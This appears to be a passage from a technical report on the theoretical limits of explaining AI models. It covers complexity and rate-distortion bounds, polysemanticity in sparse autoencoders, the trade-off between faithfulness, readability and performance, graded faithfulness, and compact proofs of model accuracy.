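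Rao's proof covers this case by replacing the model's outputs on the missing inputs with simple ones, which gives a model with a shorter program. Rao then argues that this program plus a list of corrections would describe the original in fewer bits than K(f), which is impossible. But the corrections can take as many bits as the simplification saved. In the example, they are the 524,288 table entries, so there is no contradiction. Rao also concludes that a perfect explanation must be as complex as the model, but this fails for average error for the same reason.

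A weaker bound still holds when error is averaged over the inputs that occur. An explanation with no average error must be at least as long as the shortest program that matches the model on those inputs, and that program may be far shorter than K(f).

Even when the data cover every input, the unavoidable error can be negligible. Suppose a model outputs 0 for all but one of the million combinations. Naming the exception takes about 20 bits, and an explanation that omits it is wrong on one input in a million. Rao argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error at once. The complexity gap theorem does not establish this by itself, because it rules out zero error but not small error.

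### How much accuracy a given length allows

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory addresses the size of the error. The rate is the number of bits in a description, and the distortion is its average error. The theory gives the lowest rate that keeps the distortion within a chosen limit. For a long table of random yes-or-no outputs, of which a share D may be wrong, the lowest rate per entry is

1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

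For a table with 1,048,576 entries, this gives:

| Share of outputs that may be wrong | Bits per entry | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,049,000 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 748,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 557,000 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 198,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Rao's stronger claim about such tables, that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, is false. An explanation that lists the outputs for 60% of the inputs and guesses "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about 20% of all inputs. Rao's proof method, which counts how many short programs exist, works only for explanations of up to about 18% of the table's length.

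Unlike random tables, trained models have regularities that an explanation can exploit. Rao considers models whose output changes gradually and describes them with a grid of cells, each with a single value. Suppose the features range from 0 to 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the explanation must be accurate to within 0.1. With two features, 64 cells are enough, but with ten, the same construction uses 16 intervals per feature, or about 1.1 trillion cells.

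That is the size of a grid, but many models have a shorter description, such as a weighted sum. Rao's lower bound cannot hold for every gradually changing function, since a model with a constant output needs only one number. Explaining a small region doesn't require a grid either. Within a distance of 0.1 of one applicant, the output can change by at most 0.1, so that applicant's own score is accurate enough for the whole region.

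### Sparse features as a lossy code

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) apply the same theory to sparse autoencoders. They treat the autoencoder as a sender that transmits an activation's active features and a receiver that rebuilds the activation from them. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is the average squared error of the reconstruction. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which measures how much each feature mixes concepts.

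In their simplified model, each activation is a sum of concepts that point in perpendicular directions, each with a length of 1. If every feature represents one concept, then

rate + distortion = average number of concepts present

Suppose "Texas" and "capital" always occur together. Two separate features reproduce the activation exactly, but both have to be active, and removing one adds an error of 1. A single feature for the pair also reproduces the activation exactly. Training that rewards few active features and small errors therefore favors the combined feature, which is harder to name. Some of the grouping then happens during training, before an analyst merges anything.

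Mencattini and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained autoencoders on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts could not all be perpendicular. Nobody knows the true concepts in real language models, so the researchers derived conditions that any valid measure of mixing should meet. None of the widely used measures clearly met them on autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma. A measure that relies on a language model to interpret features did worse than much simpler ones.

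*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the network as a compressor too. A layer compresses its input as far as the task allows, and a sparse autoencoder then compresses the layer's activations. The layer's error is the drop in task performance, while the autoencoder's error is the difference between the original and reconstructed activations. The comparison of ICE and FACE showed that these two errors can diverge.

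### The four-way conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task and the model's performance. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This report calls that perfect fidelity rather than faithfulness. They note that the definition could also cover the process behind the outputs if the model's internal states were counted as part of its output.

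Let x be an input, y an output and Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives y in response to x. Let ℓ be the length of a completely faithful explanation of the model's response to x, in bits. Suzuki and Wang prove that

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The first term is the log perplexity, which is low when the model gives y a high probability. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. The constant c is the same for every model, input and output, but depends on the program that interprets explanations.

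The proof uses the explanation as part of a program for y. Since the explanation determines all the probabilities, a standard coding method can assign each output a code word, with shorter words for more probable outputs. The code word for y is about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits long. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together produce y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program for y. The logarithm of ℓ accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

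For a single response, the bound is modest. C(y | x) can't be much larger than the length of y, because a program can contain the output. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, quoting that answer is a completely faithful explanation by this definition. For example, "the model rejects this applicant" is a short, exact explanation of a loan decision, although it gives the applicant no reason.

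The same coding argument gives a much larger bound for one explanation that has to cover many prompts. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of a million people, and the dates follow no pattern. Each date takes about 8.5 bits, so a complete explanation needs about 8.5 million bits, or 1.2 million characters at 7 bits each. It can be short only if one of four conditions gives way:

| Condition given up | Example |
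|---|---|
| Complex task | Everyone was born on January 1 |
| Good performance | The model gives every date the same probability |
| Readable explanation | A list of a million birthdays |
| Complete faithfulness | "The model recalls dates from its training data" |

Suzuki and Wang use length as a proxy for readability, since nobody can take in an explanation that is too long. They conclude that most applications should give up complete faithfulness, because the tasks are complex and users want both good performance and readable explanations. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behavior that matter for the application, and designing AI governance assuming that explanations are always incomplete.

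### What the limit leaves open

Complex outputs do not always need a long explanation. A sequence of 1,000 fresh coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but no model can predict it, so the best possible log perplexity is also 1,000. The explanation "all sequences are equally likely" is short and complete. Under the bound, an explanation must be long only when the right answers are complex and the model still predicts them well, as with memorized facts.

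Nobody can calculate this complexity for a task such as writing useful text. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is high, on the grounds that text generation did not work well until large language models arrived. A model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation, but a very long one. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits of weights. They estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about 14 years.

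Whether a short explanation is complete also depends on what the reader already knows. If the program that interprets explanations already contains the million birthdays, "the model gives the correct date" is a complete explanation, and the constant c accounts for the difference. Similarly, the concept "Texas" is a short explanation only for someone who knows what Texas is.

Length is only a rough guide to readability. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits and its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. A very short program may take billions of steps to run, too many for a reader to follow. A longer explanation with familiar terms and worked examples may be easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring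 simplicity by description length instead of the number of active features helped researchers avoid unwanted feature splitting in sparse autoencoders.

The four-way result also applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave open how short an explanation can be if it is allowed to be slightly wrong.

### Faithfulness by degree

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers kept finding counterexamples to explanation methods and declaring the methods unfaithful. They expected this to continue, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They wrote that the explanation and the reasoning must therefore differ on some inputs, by the pigeonhole principle.

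Some groupings lose no fidelity, but it is reasonable to expect some loss when explaining large models. A single counterexample does not show whether a method fails once in a million cases or half the time.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed two ways to grade faithfulness, to establish when an explanation method is faithful enough to be useful. One is to grade it for each model and task, since a method may work for judging movie reviews but not for answering questions. The other is to grade it for regions of the input, or even single inputs, so that users know which explanations to trust. They left the exact measures to later work.

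Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against grading explanations by people's judgments, because people can only assess whether an explanation is convincing. They suggested that giving a judge a convincing but false explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse than giving the judge a plainly poor one.

### Compact proofs

Mathematical proofs can be used to grade an explanation without relying on human judgment. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small networks to prove that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without much lowering the accuracy it guarantees.

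Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out that the models attend more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most attention. They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees. Wherever a strategy left part of the model unexplained, they had to assume the worst possible value for that part.

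| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's paths separately and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention to group smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

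The models were about 99.9% accurate throughout. The proofs guaranteed lower accuracy because they discarded information. For example, a proof that groups all numbers well below the largest checks only the worst case in the group.

The correction in the last comparison deals with another kind of lost information. Suppose a model answers correctly if the sum of two contributions is positive, and both depend on the same number, which has two possible values. For one value the contributions are 5 and −4, and for the other they are −5 and 6. The sum is 1 in both cases, so the model is always right. A proof that finds the minimum of each contribution separately gets −5 and −4, which add up to −9, so it cannot guarantee a correct answer. It ignores that these minimums occur at different values of the shared number and so can't occur together. The correction moves the part of one contribution that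 depends on the shared number into the other before taking the minimums.

Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful accounts gave stronger guarantees at the same proof length. Some proofs replaced the full attention pattern with a single direction that represents the size of a number. These proofs could guarantee higher accuracy for models in which this direction was more dominant.

The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the proof had to assume that the resulting errors combined in the worst way. This made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. An explanation may therefore be nearly accurate even if nobody can find a short proof that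 it is.

A proof can also help choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of shuffling a deck of cards. According to one existing explanation, each neuron responds identically to all elements within certain blocks, called cosets. If so, a proof needs to check only one element per block. In one example, the proof based on this grouping guaranteed only 0% accuracy, while a proof based on a new explanation guaranteed 100%. The new explanation also gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks.

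A guarantee of 0% does not prove that an explanation is false, since a better proof might derive a higher guarantee from the same explanation. All these networks were also small and performed tasks with exact rules. In May 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that it was an open problem to extend compact proofs to much larger models with useful guarantees.
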